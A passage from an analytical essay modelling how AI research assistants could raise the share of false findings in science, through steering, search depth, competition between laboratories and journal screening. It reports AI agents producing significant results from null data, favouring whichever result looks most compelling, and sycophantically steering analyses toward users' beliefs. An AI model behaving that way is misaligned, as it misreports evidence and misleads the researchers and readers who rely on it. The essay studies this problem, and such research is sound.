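| Steering rate, s = 0.05 | 56% | 58% | 59% |
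| Search depth, m = 2.3 | 56% | 59% | 66% |
| Search depth, m = 76 | 56% | 86% | 92% |
| Prior, π = 0.05 | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| Prior, π = 0.50 | 12.5% | 18% | 26% |
| Power of 0.20 | 69% | 74% | 84% |
| Power of 0.80 | 36% | 55% | 58% |

The prior matters most for the level of the false share, which ranges from 12.5% to 73% before any steering. For the size of the shift, it's search depth. Depending on m, the same amount of steering adds 3 points or 30. (The 92% is higher than the 90% of hypotheses that are false. At that depth the field's false-positive rate, 42%, exceeds its power of 35%, so a positive result is slight evidence against the hypothesis.)

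The uncertainties in a, s and m also multiply. With all three at their low values, the weak field's false share rises by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. With a = 0.8, s = 0.5 and m = 76, the weak field's share reaches 86%, and the strong field's rises from 6% to 32%.

Power is the best measured of these inputs, and the steering rate is mostly a guess. The evidence for the prior, AI use and search depth falls in between.

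New results make it harder to defend a single guess for s. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment after correcting errors in the data file, which had assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as before. Of the agents whose analyses passed review, 59% reported a significant effect in the direction of their assigned belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. The margin of error allows for a true rate of up to about 10%, and the experiment covers only one question, but the results suggest that merely telling a current model what you believe may have little effect on its estimates.

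GPT-6-Luna, the model that found an effect in 97 of 99 empty datasets, ignored its assigned beliefs about immigration. But in another test, when the researchers asked it for a policy brief on immigration that would lead with the most compelling finding, it leaned towards a significant result, whichever side that helped. Some requests came from a team that favours more immigration and others from a team that favours less. The agent led with the same analysis, which found that immigration lowers support for welfare, in 13 of 20 runs for the first team and 11 of 20 for the second.

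For such models, s is roughly the share of AI-assisted studies in which someone asks for a striking result. Nobody has counted those studies. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes how Meta now audits finished sessions for signs of p-hacking, which could supply a count for that company. The signs include searching across metrics or time windows, dropping data after seeing the results, and extending an experiment that has already produced results. The audit can't rely on wording alone, since asking for a valid reason to remove a date can sound like diligence.

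A few such requests can do as much harm as mild steering across many studies. Suppose a tenth of AI-assisted studies ask for a compelling finding, and the agent reports one 88% of the time when there is no effect, as GPT-6.1-Sol did. At a = 0.8, the weak field gets 105 false positives per 1,000 hypotheses, about the same as the 108 from steering half of the AI-assisted studies to a depth of five. Its false share is 72%, compared with 66% under steering. The first few extra tests find most of the real effects that a search can find, and later ones add mainly false positives.

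The same model's search depth also varies with the task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna data from a well-known study of 410 fast-food restaurants, collected before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They told it which research design to use and asked for the most statistically compelling finding, then repeated the request on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. The agent was 1.9 times as likely to choose its original analysis when the result was significant. If the minimum wage had no effect, that analysis would be significant in about 9.5% of the cases where the agent reported it. This corresponds to an m of about 2, compared with 76 on the employment trial.

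### Where the steered studies are

Pollanen argues that a field testing a mix of more and less likely hypotheses is less reliable than its average prior suggests. In his example, which assumes power of 0.80, predictive value is 64% if every hypothesis has a prior of 0.10, but averages 51% across two subfields with priors of 0.02 and 0.18.

That penalty comes from giving both subfields equal weight. The safer subfield produces more of the positive findings, and pooling all the findings gives 64% again. If every study has the same α and power, the field's share of false findings depends only on the average prior.

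That condition fails if steering is concentrated in studies of unlikely hypotheses. Suppose the steered 40% of studies in the weak field have a prior of 0.05 and the other 60% have a prior of 0.133, which keeps the average at 0.10. The false share is then 71% instead of 66%. This seems realistic, since exploratory work offers more outcomes to choose from and tends to involve vaguer requests. But steering could instead be concentrated in studies of likelier hypotheses if researchers mostly reserve their agents for well-planned projects.

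### What researchers would have done alone

So far, the baseline has been a field of people who run one test and report it. Real researchers also p-hack, and only the search beyond what they would have done alone counts as an effect of AI. Suppose the researchers behind the steered 40% of studies in the weak field would have searched to a depth of three without help. The field's false share would then have been 61% before assistants arrived. Assistants searching to a depth of five would raise it to 66%, so AI would add 5 points instead of 10. If the researchers would have reached a depth of five alone, AI would add nothing.

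Some comparisons suggest that people select among analyses more aggressively than agents do. Miao and colleagues used their agents' logs to map 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration data, and checked where the human teams' results fell. Of the significant human results, 40% were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

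Selective reporting by the human teams could produce this pattern, but so could a wider choice of methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and their results can look extreme when compared only with the agents' results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) also found that their 150 Claude Code agents explored a narrower range of choices than human finance researchers and missed some approaches that people use.

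The evidence on breadth is mixed, though. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* reports that Codex matched the human teams' methodological diversity and Claude Code produced nearly three times as many specifications.

Even if agents select results less in each run, a researcher can easily rerun them until a run gives the answer they want. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* reports that independent runs on the same data often gave opposite answers on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

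### A case where assistants lower the rate

If an assistant searches less than the person it replaces, the share of false findings falls. Suppose everyone in the weak field used to search to a depth of five, so that 70% of positive findings were false. Researchers now hand 80% of the studies to assistants that search to a depth of 2.3, as the models in He and colleagues' experiments did when asked a neutral question. They still do the other 20% themselves, searching to a depth of five.

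The field's false-positive rate falls from 22.6% to 13.4%, and its power from 88% to 68%. Per 1,000 hypotheses, false findings fall from 204 to 121, and true ones from 88 to 68. The share of findings that are false falls from 70% to 64%, or from 85% to 78% if searching never added any power.

This requires researchers who p-hacked a lot before and assistants that don't p-hack even when their users would like a positive result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 met the second condition on the minimum-wage data. In 97% of runs, it declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result, and it was no more likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis was significant. In one run, it explained that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. The model may have behaved well partly because it sometimes recognised the famous study, but hiding the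 data's origin made almost no difference. On the fictional employment trial, however, the same model reported a significant finding in 74% of datasets with no effect, so researchers can't rely on it to show the same restraint on every task.

Assistants could also lower the rate by reporting every analysis they run, with the main one fixed before anyone sees a result. In the same example, this would reduce m to 1 for the 80% of studies that use assistants. False findings would fall further, to 77 per 1,000 hypotheses, but true findings would also fall, to 46. The false share would be 63%, barely lower than with a depth of 2.3.

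Gao and Xiao show that reporting every valid analysis has become affordable. In their system, one agent lists the defensible ways to analyse a published paper's data, a second rejects the invalid ones before any results exist, a third runs the rest, and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal, and each took some hours of computing and cost tens of dollars. The direction of the published effects mostly held up across the valid analyses, but their statistical significance often didn't. Five of the ten papers included a claim of robustness that their own data did not support.

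## Adding competition between laboratories

The calculations so far treat AI use and the steering rate as fixed. Competition could raise both, because a steered study is more likely to produce something publishable. In the weak field, a study steered to a depth of five ends in a positive result 29% of the time, compared with 8% for a single planned test. In the strong field, the figures are 61% and 42.5%. If positive results help researchers get jobs, those with steering assistants will get more of the jobs, and their students will learn to work the same way, even if nobody intends to mislead.

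*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models this process for research without AI. It assumes that scientists never cheat and don't adjust their methods to get ahead. Methods spread only because the laboratories that use them publish more and train more of the next generation. The paper compares this to giraffes' necks, which grew longer over generations although no giraffe stretched its own.

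### The rules of the model

The simulated field has 100 laboratories. Each has a power, W, and an effort, e. Power here is the probability that a laboratory's whole procedure, from design to interpretation, supports a hypothesis that is true. This is broader than statistical power, since a laboratory that declared every hypothesis correct would have a W of 1. Effort stands for rigour and runs from 1 to 100. Together they determine the false-positive rate:

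α = W / [1 + (1−W)e]

False positives increase with power at a given level of effort, and decrease with effort at a given level of power. The model assumes that effort doesn't affect power, which is unusual because better data would normally lower both error rates. Smaldino and McElreath defend this assumption by supposing that researchers choose their procedures after seeing the data, and so keep finding effects even when their samples are poor.

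Rigour also takes time. In each time step, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

The table shows the results of both formulas when W = 0.8 and the prior (the model's "base rate") is 0.1. The last column is h multiplied by the chance that a new hypothesis gives a positive result.

| Effort (e) | False-positive rate | Share of false findings | Studies started per time step | Positive findings per time step |
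|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 36% | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 20% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 67% | 88% | 1.00 | 0.68 |

A laboratory with an effort of 1 produces 8.7 times as many positive findings as one with an effort of 75. This is mostly because each of its studies is 5.4 times as likely to give a positive result. It starts only 1.6 times as many studies. The low-effort laboratory also makes more true discoveries per time step, 0.08 compared with 0.05, so a hiring committee that could count only correct findings would still prefer it.

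Journals in the model publish every replication and every positive result on a new hypothesis, but no null results on new hypotheses. A laboratory earns one point for a new finding and half a point for a replication, whatever its outcome. When another laboratory tries to replicate a finding, the original laboratory gains a tenth of a point if the replication succeeds and loses 100 points if it fails.

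At the end of each time step, one laboratory closes and another opens. The model picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten more, and the one with the most points becomes the parent of the new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's power, effort and replication rate, but each trait that the experimenters allow to vary has a 1% chance of mutating, typically by about 0.01 for power and by about one point for effort.

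### What happened in the simulations

Smaldino and McElreath ran each version 50 times, for a million time steps per run. When they began, without replication, and fixed effort while letting power vary, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1. Every study then gave a positive result, so 90% of findings were false, the same endpoint as Pollanen's collapse. They consider this unrealistic, because no laboratory could get away with confirming everything.

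The second version seems closer to real life. It held power at 0.8, as if institutions enforced it, and let effort vary, starting from 75. Effort fell steadily, which moved the field down the rows of the table. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model from its written description and matched the final values of both versions to within 1%.

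Rebuilding the model also exposed a programming error in a third version, where laboratories began by devoting 1% of their studies to replication and this rate could evolve. The original code did not use each laboratory's own rate. In the corrected model, almost all studies had become replications after about 730,000 steps. This makes sense because a careful test of a new hypothesis produces a publishable result only one time in eight, while a replication always does. But selection favoured quick, careless replications, so effort kept falling. Eventually careless tests of new hypotheses brought greater rewards than replications, and laboratories went back to testing new hypotheses. The false-positive rate reached 0.67, the value in the table's last row.

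Forcing laboratories to replicate didn't stop the decline either. When half of studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its lowest level. To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath compared careful laboratories (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15) in a simpler version without evolution. With enough replication, the careful laboratories could score higher on average, but some careless ones avoided getting caught and had the highest scores. Because the highest-scoring of ten laboratories becomes the parent, a few lucky careless ones can matter more than the average.

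The main result does not seem to depend on a winner-takes-all job market. Kohrt and colleagues point out that in a later model, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, laboratories reproduced in proportion to their scores and the results were qualitatively similar.

### Two ways to represent an assistant

At the same level of effort, an assistant could let a laboratory complete more studies, or it could produce more false positives. Both effects are additions to Smaldino and McElreath's model, and the calculations below illustrate them with W = 0.8 and a prior of 0.1. The second column shows how much more a careful laboratory publishes with the assistant. The last column shows the ratio of a careless laboratory's publications to a careful one's when both have the assistant.

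| What the assistant does | Output of a careful laboratory (e = 75) | Its share of false findings | Advantage of carelessness (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1.00 | 36% | 8.7 |
| Raises everyone's output by 75% | 1.75 | 36% | 8.7 |
| Saves half a time step on every study | 1.45 | 36% | 12.0 |
| Makes rigorous work as fast as careless work | 1.60 | 36% | 5.4 |
| Steers half of all studies to a depth of five | 1.63 | 61% | 6.5 |

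The 75% figure is the gap in working papers from Anthropic's survey. If every laboratory that adopts AI gains this much, AI use will spread, but the extra output alone won't change the share of false findings. Careless laboratories will keep the same advantage they had before. The spread could still do harm if the first adopters happen to be less careful than their rivals, because their other habits would spread along with AI.

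In practice, an assistant may speed up some parts of research more than others. A study in the model takes 1.6 time steps at an effort of 75 and one step at an effort of 1. An assistant that saves half a step on chores such as formatting shortens the careful study by 31% and the careless one by 50%, so selection for carelessness gets stronger. If the assistant speeds up checking instead, selection for carelessness gets weaker.

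*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model without false positives or competition for jobs. In the model, a researcher first finds out how promising a project is, then either abandons it or spends time developing it. If AI saves time on the first stage, or on the chores needed for any publication, starting another project becomes more attractive, so the researcher refines each paper less. Papers become more thorough only if AI speeds up the refinement itself.

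In another model, the effect of extra output can depend on which authors get it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory work and less demanding work designed to get accepted. With the paper's illustrative values, exploration can survive if reviewers are careful, but it stops being stable when authors who choose the less demanding work can produce twice as many papers. By the same formula, 29% more papers would be enough. Raising output equally for both kinds of work would not change which kind authors choose.

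The table's last row shows a laboratory with a sycophantic assistant. The laboratory is as careful as before, but the assistant steers half of its studies, which raises its false-positive rate to 14%. Without an assistant, its effort would have to fall from 75 to 24 to reach that rate. With the assistant, the laboratory publishes 63% more than an equally careful rival without one, and most of its findings are now false.

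Suppose a fifth of laboratories start with such an assistant, and that laboratories produce successors in proportion to their publications. The share with the assistant then rises to 29% after one generation, 40% after two and 52% after three. Over those three generations, the field's share of false findings rises from 43% to 52%, and it would reach 61% if every laboratory ended up with the assistant. With a fixed steering rate, it would have stayed at 43%.

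Steering also slightly weakens the selection for low effort, because careful laboratories already get some extra positive results from their assistants. If effort has already fallen to 1, adding the assistant raises the share of findings that are false only from 88% to about 90%. In this model, an assistant raises that share most in fields where laboratories are still careful.

A laboratory can have both kinds of assistance at once. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI raises both the number of publications and the amount of spurious evidence in each. In the illustration, a laboratory that ran 75% more studies than its rival and used a steering assistant would publish 2.9 times as much.

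None of these changes reverses the direction of selection. Even if rigour took no extra time, a careless laboratory would publish 5.4 times as much as a careful one, because it would still get more positive results. Selection would favour careful work only if effort increased the number of positive results.

### When effort leads to better hypotheses

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, introduced a way for it to do so. In their version, a laboratory that puts in more effort also chooses better hypotheses, by reading the literature or working out a theory. The probability that its hypothesis is true is

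prior = [b₀ + b₁(e−1)] / e

With b₀ = 0.01 and b₁ = 0.25, this rises from 1% at the lowest effort towards 25% at the highest. Stewart and Plotkin also changed the false-positive formula so that a careful laboratory can keep its rate close to a low minimum even if its methods are very powerful.

The simulations covered three kinds of field, all without replication. In the first, every hypothesis had a 1% chance of being true, and effort collapsed as in the earlier model. Effort also collapsed in the second, where every hypothesis had a 25% chance. In the third, laboratories could raise the chance from 1% towards 25% by working harder. Effort rose, and false positives became rare. So laboratories did better science when they had to work for good hypotheses than when they were given equally good ones.

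Stewart and Plotkin's formulas illustrate the reason, assuming that the minimum false-positive rate is 4% and that extra effort doesn't cause a laboratory to miss true effects. At an effort of 7, a laboratory publishes 0.21 findings per time step. If it cuts its effort to 2, the chance that its hypotheses are true falls from 22% to 13%. It still rejects most of the false ones, so it has fewer findings to publish, and its output drops to 0.19. If good hypotheses take no effort to find, the same cut raises output from 0.24 to 0.29.

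However, a laboratory that puts in the minimum effort and confirms everything publishes one finding per time step, almost five times as many as the careful one. Stewart and Plotkin accordingly found that bad science is always a stable outcome. Good science is also stable in this model, because methods change gradually and the first steps towards carelessness reduce a laboratory's publications. An assistant that changes a laboratory's methods all at once might take it past the stage where carelessness reduces its publications.

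The reversal depends on both the choice of hypotheses and the assumption that careful work can get the false-positive rate down to a low level. In Stewart and Plotkin's main example, that level can't be higher than 8%. When they set their formulas to match Smaldino and McElreath's, bad science evolved even with the choice of hypotheses. Under those formulas, once methods reach maximum power, they confirm every false hypothesis no matter how much effort goes into testing it. Holding power at 0.8 doesn't help. With Stewart and Plotkin's prior in the original model, output still rises as effort falls, from 0.15 at an effort of 75 to 0.26 at 15 and 0.67 at 1.

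A sycophantic assistant could undermine this second condition. If a careful laboratory has a false-positive rate of 5%, steering 17% of its studies to a depth of five would raise the rate above 8%. This assumes that the steering doesn't depend on how careful the laboratory is, which may be too pessimistic because careful researchers could ask more neutral questions.

An AI assistant that supplied strong hypotheses without any work from researchers would remove the reward for effort, but one that helped diligent researchers identify even better hypotheses would protect good science. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, doubling b₁ to 0.5 allows a minimum false-positive rate above 10%. The second kind of assistant would have to judge ideas better than the models Bao and colleagues tested, which seldom marked weak ideas down.

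### Publication pressure and funding

Laboratories also compete for money, which can change hands much faster than jobs. Grimes, Bauch and Ioannidis (2018), in *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure*, divided a field's researchers into three groups:

- Diligent researchers start with 65% of the funding and submit 5% of their false positives to journals.
- Careless researchers start with 33% and submit 10%.
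- Unethical researchers start with 2%, and submit dubious or manipulated results on top of what a diligent researcher would.

In each funding cycle, every group receives money in proportion to how much it published in the previous one. Journals fill 90% of their space with positive results. Nobody changes groups, so the quality of the literature changes only because funding shifts between groups.

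The diligent group lost ground, especially in fields with many false positives, because carelessness gives a larger advantage there. According to the formulas, if true positives outnumber false ones by four to one before screening, a careless researcher submits only 1% more positive results than a diligent one with the same funding. The difference rises to 17% when false positives outnumber true ones by four to one. Steered studies also have a much larger publication advantage in the weak field than in the strong one. Competition therefore probably spreads steering most in fields where findings are already least reliable.

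Grimes and colleagues also found that shrinking budgets reduce the share of published results that are reproducible, and growing budgets increase it. They attribute this to stronger or weaker competition, but in their equations one group's advantage over another doesn't depend on the total budget. The effect comes from their assumption that money is added and removed in the three groups' original proportions. New money therefore helps the diligent group recover, while cuts take 65% of the lost money from diligent researchers even after their share of the funding has fallen below that. So the model gives little reason to expect that a budget cut alone would make researchers use AI assistants less carefully.

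### Evidence that laboratories evolve this way

Selection works as these models describe only if publications help careers, careless methods produce more publications, and new laboratories adopt the methods of successful ones.

The best evidence is about careers. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by CNRS, the French national research organisation, which found that new recruits had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Longer author lists may explain part of the increase. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge quality, and that a researcher's topic and reputation matter too.

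AI users do seem to publish more and advance faster. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* found that natural scientists who adopted AI, mostly conventional machine learning, published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't. Junior scientists who adopted it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for others. Better-placed researchers may have been more likely to adopt AI, although the productivity gap remained when the study compared people with similar early careers. But teams that used AI had an average of two junior members, compared with nearly three on other teams, which is a reason to doubt that AI users' methods will spread through their students.

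The evidence on language models is newer and more disputed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reported that scientists who began using them to draft manuscripts produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. It dated adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of a scientist's abstracts. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) objected that this method creates an apparent rise in output even if the models have no effect. This is probably because a month with several submissions offers more chances for a flag. The comment found such a rise in a simulation with no true effect and in tests on real preprints with random flags, neutral keywords, or data from before ChatGPT. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examined the problem and still found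 an association.

These studies concern AI use in general, so they correspond to the first extension, in which output rises and the false-positive rate stays the same. None of them tested whether researchers with more sycophantic assistants publish more. That seems likely wherever journals prefer positive results, but it is an assumption. Grimes and colleagues mention studies that found no clear link between some productivity incentives and biased results, though they caution that such incentives may come with practices that also improve quality.

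There is even less evidence on whether methods evolve. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in social and behavioural science, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24 and did not rise over that period, despite decades of advice to use larger samples. This is consistent with career incentives outweighing good advice, but inertia could also explain it, and the model predicts that methods get worse rather than stay the same.

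Career incentives can also keep statistical power low without inheritance. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a model by Higginson and Munafò in which researchers do best by seeking novel results with small studies that have only 10% to 40% power. If researchers respond to incentives directly, as in that model, a practice can spread within a few years.

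### Whether AI changes faster than laboratories

Laboratories evolve very slowly in Smaldino and McElreath's simulations. One laboratory in 100 closes at each time step, so a laboratory lasts about 100 steps and a full run covers some 10,000 lifetimes. Much of the slowness comes from the mutations, which occur in only 1% of new laboratories and change effort by about a point. The simulations show the direction of selection, but their time steps don't translate into years. Liu and colleagues say that time in their model doesn't translate into years either.

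With AI, laboratories don't have to wait for mutations, because they can adopt an assistant in an afternoon. If the practice then spread only through students, it would still take decades. Junior scientists take 7.3 to 8.7 years to lead a project, and if that is roughly one generation, the three generations in the earlier illustration would last 22 to 26 years. Researchers can copy a successful colleague much sooner, and Smaldino and McElreath expect such copying to speed up the process. Funding decisions also recur every few years.

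Even these faster routes are slow compared with the release of new models. Stating a belief steered Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no detectable effect on Sonnet 5.5. A single update can raise or lower the steering rate for all of a model's users before one group of doctoral students has graduated, so competition for jobs has too little time to select for any particular model's quirks.

Competition between laboratories can select for habits that persist when the AI model is updated, such as asking for the most compelling finding, rerunning an agent until it gives a positive result, or deleting the agent's warnings from the write-up. A laboratory can pass these habits on to its students whichever model it uses. The habits could also counteract an improvement in the models if researchers learn to phrase their requests to get around a new assistant's caution.

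So far, the scientific literature seems to be changing more slowly than the technology. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) found that only 1.1% of scientific publications in 2024 used foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI assistants, without modifying them. Researchers report far higher usage in surveys, perhaps because many papers don't mention an assistant that wrote some of the code. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025 and found that language models still had a limited overall effect on research. It looked at features such as the papers' vocabulary, topics and structure, so it can't rule out a rise in false findings.

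Over the next few years, new models and wider adoption will therefore probably change the amount of steering more than competition for jobs will. A fixed steering rate is reasonable for calculations over that period if someone remeasures it after each major model release. Over a decade or more, a fixed rate is likely to be too low in fields that reward positive results and rarely check them.

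## Adding journals that screen papers

The journals in Smaldino and McElreath's simulations publish every positive result on a new hypothesis. Real editors and referees reject many of them, and in fields that analyse existing data they usually ask first for robustness checks, such as showing that the effect holds with other control variables or in a different sample. If this screening catches most of the false findings that assistants help to produce, the rate of false findings in journals will change much less than the calculations so far suggest.

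### Why robustness checks carried information

A list of favourable checks is evidence for a hypothesis only if an author would have struggled to assemble one had the hypothesis been false. This used to be difficult because each extra analysis took somebody's time, so an author who reported ten checks had probably not run many more than ten. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) describes how an author can now ask Claude Code to replicate an analysis and add any number of variations.

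In *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, Sekeres works out how a longer search affects the evidence. Suppose a journal accepts papers with at least k favourable tests, and the author can run n tests before choosing which to submit. An editor who forgets about the search will treat the k tests as if they were the only ones, but the strength of the evidence depends on the chance that at least k of the n tests come out favourable. If k stays fixed while n grows, that chance approaches 1 for false hypotheses as well as true ones, so in the limit acceptance provides no evidence about whether a hypothesis is true.

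The table shows this for the weak field (π = 0.10, power = 0.35, α = 0.05), assuming that the tests are independent and the journal requires three favourable ones.

| Tests the author can run | False hypotheses that pass | True hypotheses that pass | False share of accepted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 4% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 74% | 12% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 99% | 41% |
| 50 | 46% | nearly 100% | 81% |
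| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Some searching helps when journals screen papers, because authors who can run only three tests get only 4% of their true hypotheses accepted. For authors who can run 50 tests, the requirement has little effect.

Steered studies can make a journal's screening much less effective even when they are a minority. Suppose researchers working alone can run ten tests, and assistants then take over 40% of studies and run 50. (The two GPT models that Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding searched to depths of 41 and 76.) The false share of accepted findings rises from 12% to 67%. If the journal required only one favourable test, the share would rise from 79% to 85%. Readers are still better off with the stricter journal, but its advantage is much smaller than before.

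The journal could require more favourable tests. When authors can run 50 tests, requiring ten favourable ones instead of three cuts the false share from 81% to less than 1%. But the editor then has to know roughly how many tests authors can run. Editors rarely observe this number, and it may change with every new model.

### A journal that sets its rule first

In 2026, Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell built a fuller model, in which researchers decide how long to search. The blogger dyb summarises it in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. The journal first commits to a rule that sets the chance of acceptance based on the evidence an author discloses. The researcher has a hypothesis that is null, moderate or extreme, but she doesn't know which. She runs one test at a time, pays a fixed cost for each, and sees a p-value that is correlated with the previous one.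 After each test, she decides whether another is worth the cost. When she stops, she discloses whichever results give her the best chance under the journal's rule, and the journal can't tell what she left out.

Fishman and Sekeres prove that as tests become easier to run, a journal gradually loses its ability to tell null hypotheses from real effects if the number of disclosed results stays fixed or grows more slowly than the number of tests a researcher can run. This happens even when authors are honest. An editor can't distinguish a careful researcher who ran 500 analyses and shows ten from someone who ran 500 to find those ten. No acceptance rule can solve this problem, because the disclosed results contain limited information.

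A stricter significance threshold does worse than asking for more favourable results, partly because the author can meet it by running more tests, while the editor still sees one significant result. For illustration, if there is no effect, an author needs 20 independent tests on average to get one p-value below 0.05, and 200 to get one below 0.005. If a test costs 1/172 of what it used to, those 200 tests cost about as much as a single test did before.

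The rule that works in the model is to require favourable checks in proportion to the number of tests researchers can run.

### The figure of 7,000 checks

Fishman and Sekeres estimated that number for economics by having Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 list the reasonable ways to analyse published papers and then run those analyses. On 39 papers that human teams had also reanalysed, most of Claude's test statistics were within 0.5 of the human ones they were matched to. A larger sample of about 100 papers gave 5,793 analyses. A mixture model fitted to their test statistics classed about 62% as null (typical t of 1.6), 31% as moderate (typical t of 3.9) and 8% as extreme (typical t of 7.9).

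The cost ratio is about 172, because the agent reproduced a paper's main results in 14 minutes and the fastest human reanalysis took 40 hours. Fishman and Sekeres took the 50 regressions reported in the median paper as the old requirement. If tests take 1/172 as long as before, a journal would need 6,994 favourable checks to hold the share of false findings at 5%.

They call that number undeliverable, and dyb describes it as a reductio. No author could usefully present 7,000 checks and no referee could read them. The agents' lists averaged only about 60 analyses per paper, so for most papers 7,000 reasonable checks probably don't exist. The calculation is meant to show that counting favourable checks no longer works as a standard, and that journals should instead judge a full set of analyses fixed in advance.

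The estimate depends on several weak inputs. The ratio of AI time to human time comes from one timing of one company's models. Fishman and Sekeres compared the models with the fastest human, and since the average reanalysis took 13 days, the true speedup could be much larger. But reproducing a stranger's paper is a different job from adding a check to one's own. An author with working code never needed 40 hours to drop a control variable, so the time needed for one more check may have fallen by much less than the time needed for a reproduction. Fishman and Sekeres's more conservative ratio is 1/103. If the requirement changes in proportion, it would still be about 4,200 checks.

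The "null" type's t is also too large for studies of no effect. It is centred on 1.6, whereas the size of t should average about 0.8 when there is no effect. A t centred on 1.6 is significant 36% of the time, about as often as a study of a real effect in the weak field. The 62% therefore probably includes many weak but real effects, as well as results that authors had already selected, so it doesn't measure the share of economics findings that are false. The extreme type has the opposite problem, because the model counts it as true even though a large t can also come from a search.

 

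How the model treats overlap between analyses probably matters most. Fishman and Sekeres estimate that consecutive analyses in a paper have a correlation of only 0.15, so they count each one as about 85% of an independent test. In He and colleagues' experiments, ten rounds of searching were equivalent to only about one and a half independent rounds. The difference may come from what each group measured. About 65% of the variation in Fishman and Sekeres's test statistics is between papers. If a lucky sample raises the test statistics of every analysis in a paper, the shared increase will appear as a difference between papers rather than as overlap between analyses. Thousands of analyses of one dataset would then provide much less evidence than the model assumes, because none of them can show whether the sample was typical.

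All the papers came from American Economic Association journals and had public data. Most were observational, and only one was a randomised trial. A laboratory experiment with one planned outcome can be analysed in far fewer reasonable ways, so the search and the number of checks could not grow nearly as much.

### If the journal chooses the checks

Sekeres also considers an editor who picks tests at random from the list of reasonable ones after the author has submitted. However long the author searched, a favourable result then multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by power divided by α, which is 7 in the weak field. As an illustration, suppose the editor picks 20 independent tests and requires at least five to be favourable. About 3% of accepted findings would be false, the same as when authors could run only three tests, but the journal would accept 88% of true hypotheses instead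 of 4%.

Screening works only if the journal keeps to its rule. An editor who likes a paper and lets the author replace a failed check with a different one brings back the selection. Journals that compete for striking results will often be tempted to allow this, but in the model they never do.

Screening also requires a finite list of reasonable tests, fixed before anyone sees the results. If authors can write the list afterwards, they can leave out the tests that fail. Sekeres adds that screening can fail even when authors have no say in the list, if the list grows as testing gets cheaper. Agents may not produce a complete list, since about a fifth of the human analyses of the immigration data used methods that Miao and colleagues' agents never tried.

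Even a complete list of tests covers only one hypothesis. Suppose a journal sees all ten reasonable tests of a hypothesis and accepts it if at least three are favourable. A false hypothesis passes 1.2% of the time. An author who privately tries 60 false hypotheses has a 50% chance of finding at least one that passes, and can then submit it and disclose all ten of its tests. Coding agents make this kind of search easy too.

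### Critical values that allow for p-hacking

A stricter threshold may be worse than a system of audits in Fishman and Sekeres's model, but the threshold is much easier for a journal to adopt. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, calculated how strict it would have to be to give the intended error rate after researchers have responded to it. Correcting for the number of tests researchers run now isn't enough, because they will run more once the threshold rises.

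In their model, a researcher collects a sample, tests it, and collects a new one if the result isn't significant. She stops at the first significant result, or when something like lost funding or a departing co-author ends the project. The probability that she completes the next round before that happens is γ. The false-positive rate is then

α / [1 − (1−α)γ]

This is Pollanen's formula for an unlimited search, with 1−γ in place of the probability of publishing a null result. McCloskey and Michaillat set γ at 0.80, because roughly a fifth of the studies in the social-science and medical records they examined never reached a result. With α = 0.05, the false-positive rate is 21%. To bring it back to 5%, each test has to use a significance level of

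α(1−γ) / (1−αγ)

which is about 1%, or a fifth of the nominal level. For a two-sided z-test, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.57. The published version, by McCloskey and Michaillat (2024), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, gives the same one-fifth rule for medical science.

In the weak field, the new critical value would lower the false share from 72% to 48%, assuming that every test uses new data.

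γ is based on records that predate AI agents. Faster searching raises γ because shorter rounds leave less time for something to interrupt the project. The table is an illustration that assumes every round takes a fixed time and interruptions are as frequent as before.

| Speed of search | γ | False-positive rate at 1.96 | Critical value needed | Average tests at that value if there is no effect |
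|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.80 | 21% | 2.57 | 5 |
| 10 times faster | 0.978 | 70% | 3.25 | 43 |
| 172 times faster | 0.9987 | 98% | 3.98 | 733 |

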